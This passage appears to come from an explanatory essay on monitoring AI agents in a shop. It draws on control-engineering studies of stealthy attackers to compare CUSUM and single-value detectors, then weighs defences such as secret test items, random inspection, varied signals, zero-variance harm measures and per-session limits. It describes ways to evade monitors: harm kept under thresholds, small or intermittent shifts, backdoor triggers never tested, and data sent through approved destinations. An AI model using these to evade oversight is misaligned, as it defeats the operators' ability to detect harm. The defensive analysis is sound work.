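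Engineers who protect power grids, factories and vehicles have studied attackers who know how the detector works. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) examines how much error such an attacker could cause without ever setting off an alarm. The attacker knows the system's equations, reads every sensor and can replace all the readings. The detector predicts each reading and measures how far the reported value is from the prediction.

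In one comparison, a CUSUM allowed less harm than a single-value test, which judges each set of readings separately, but did not eliminate it. In the long run, the upper bound on the error is √(α/b) times as large for the single-value test, where α is that test's threshold and b is the amount the CUSUM subtracts at each step. With two sensors, false-alarm rates of 1% to 10% and the smallest practical b, the ratio is about 1.5 to 2.1. In a simulated chemical reactor with other settings, it was 1.28.

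These bounds apply only to systems that settle on their own after a disturbance. In an unstable system, the error can grow without limit while neither detector raises an alarm. Something similar could happen with agents that learn from each other, since a false answer can spread after the attacker stops.

The current value of the CUSUM is also harder for an attacker to learn than a fixed threshold. Reconstructing that value requires every observation since the last reset, which Murguia and Ruths call an inherent security advantage. The shop should therefore keep the running sum where the agent and its tools cannot read it. Secrecy helps less against small, steady changes, because they hardly raise the sum whatever its current value.

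*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) describes two general weaknesses of CUSUM. It is designed for lasting changes, so its sum can fall back if the harm is intermittent, and it may be ineffective against changes smaller than those it was designed for. The paper proposes running CUSUM together with other tests, and argues that an attacker could not realistically monitor all the measurements needed to track the sum in the paper's detector.

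CUSUM's advantage over a single-value test should carry over to agents because it comes from the arithmetic of the charts. In the worst case, where an attacker controls the shop's daily count exactly, the Shewhart chart alone would miss a permanent loss of up to 29 blocks a day, while the CUSUM would miss a loss of up to about five.

The engineers' exact figures do not apply to the shop, because their systems follow known equations and no equation predicts what the shop's next customer will ask. This unpredictability makes the operator's baseline less precise, but also makes normal variation harder for an attacker to imitate.

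Few studies have directly tested agent monitors against attackers who adapt to them. For instance, most of the detection rates that Abbasi and colleagues report are for attackers who do not try to avoid detection. The engineering results are therefore a reason to prefer some designs over others, but they do not show how much harm a particular agent monitor would allow.

### Which defences reduce the hidden harm

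Reducing noise in the signal helps the shop more than improving the chart. In the earlier example, a filter fails for a random 1% of traffic. If the shop sends 200 fresh known-bad items a day, the failure raises the expected daily misses from 10 to 11.9, or by about 0.6 standard deviations, and a CUSUM would detect it in about 25 days instead of 350. If the shop reuses the same items and the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, there is an 85% chance of at least one new miss on the first day.

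These delays assume that the fault affects test items the same way as other messages. Keeping the test items secret and sending them at random times helps to ensure this. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2021) cites systems that use related methods, either encoding sensor readings in a way unknown to the attacker or adding a hidden watermark to the control signals. Neither these methods nor secret test items would expose a backdoor whose trigger the operator never sends.

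Random inspection of real sessions avoids the problem of recognisable test items, because staff can choose from sessions that have already finished. But it is slow when harm is rare. If one session in 5,000 is bad and staff read 20 a day, they will take about 250 days on average to reach a bad one. If every bad session ends in a refund, and the shop makes 200 refunds a day, reading 20 of those instead reduces the average to ten days. Staff must also be able to recognise the fraud from the records.

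Monitoring several unlike signals helps because an attack that keeps one statistic normal may disturb another. Bonczek and Bezzo study attacks that leave a detector's alarm rate unchanged, and look for traces of them in the order of the values it monitors. For example, the difference between consecutive values should switch between positive and negative at a predictable rate. They tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle and describe a worst-case attack that would still escape it.

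Too few alarms can also be a warning. The shop's session detector normally flags about 54 sessions a day, so a day with none would almost certainly mean something had broken or interfered with it. A lack of CUSUM alarms is much less informative, because a working chart has almost an even chance of going a whole year without a false alarm.

Adding signals does little against an attack that shifts each one only slightly. Nine independent charts that each shift by 0.1 standard deviations together provide only as much evidence as one chart that shifts by 0.3. The main reason to add a signal is to cover a part of the pipeline that the others miss, so a network log adds far more than a second measure of reply length.

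Direct measures of harm are usually the strongest defence because many of them have no normal variation. For example, if an agent never contacts unknown servers in normal use, a single such connection is enough to trigger an alarm. Bash and colleagues note that covert communication is impossible if the observer trying to detect it has a noiseless channel. Similarly, an attacker can't hide harm in the normal variation of a measure that has none. However, checking connections against a list of approved destinations misses data that leaves through an approved one, such as an email to a customer account that the attacker owns.

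Limiting what each session can do reduces the harm that detection misses. If no session can refund more than $50 without staff approval, the 400 bad sessions that might precede an alarm would cost at most $20,000. Without a limit, one session could cost more than that and add only one to the count. The shop can limit data exposure in the same way. If each session can read only the records of the customer it is serving, 400 bad sessions could expose at most 400 customers instead of the whole database.
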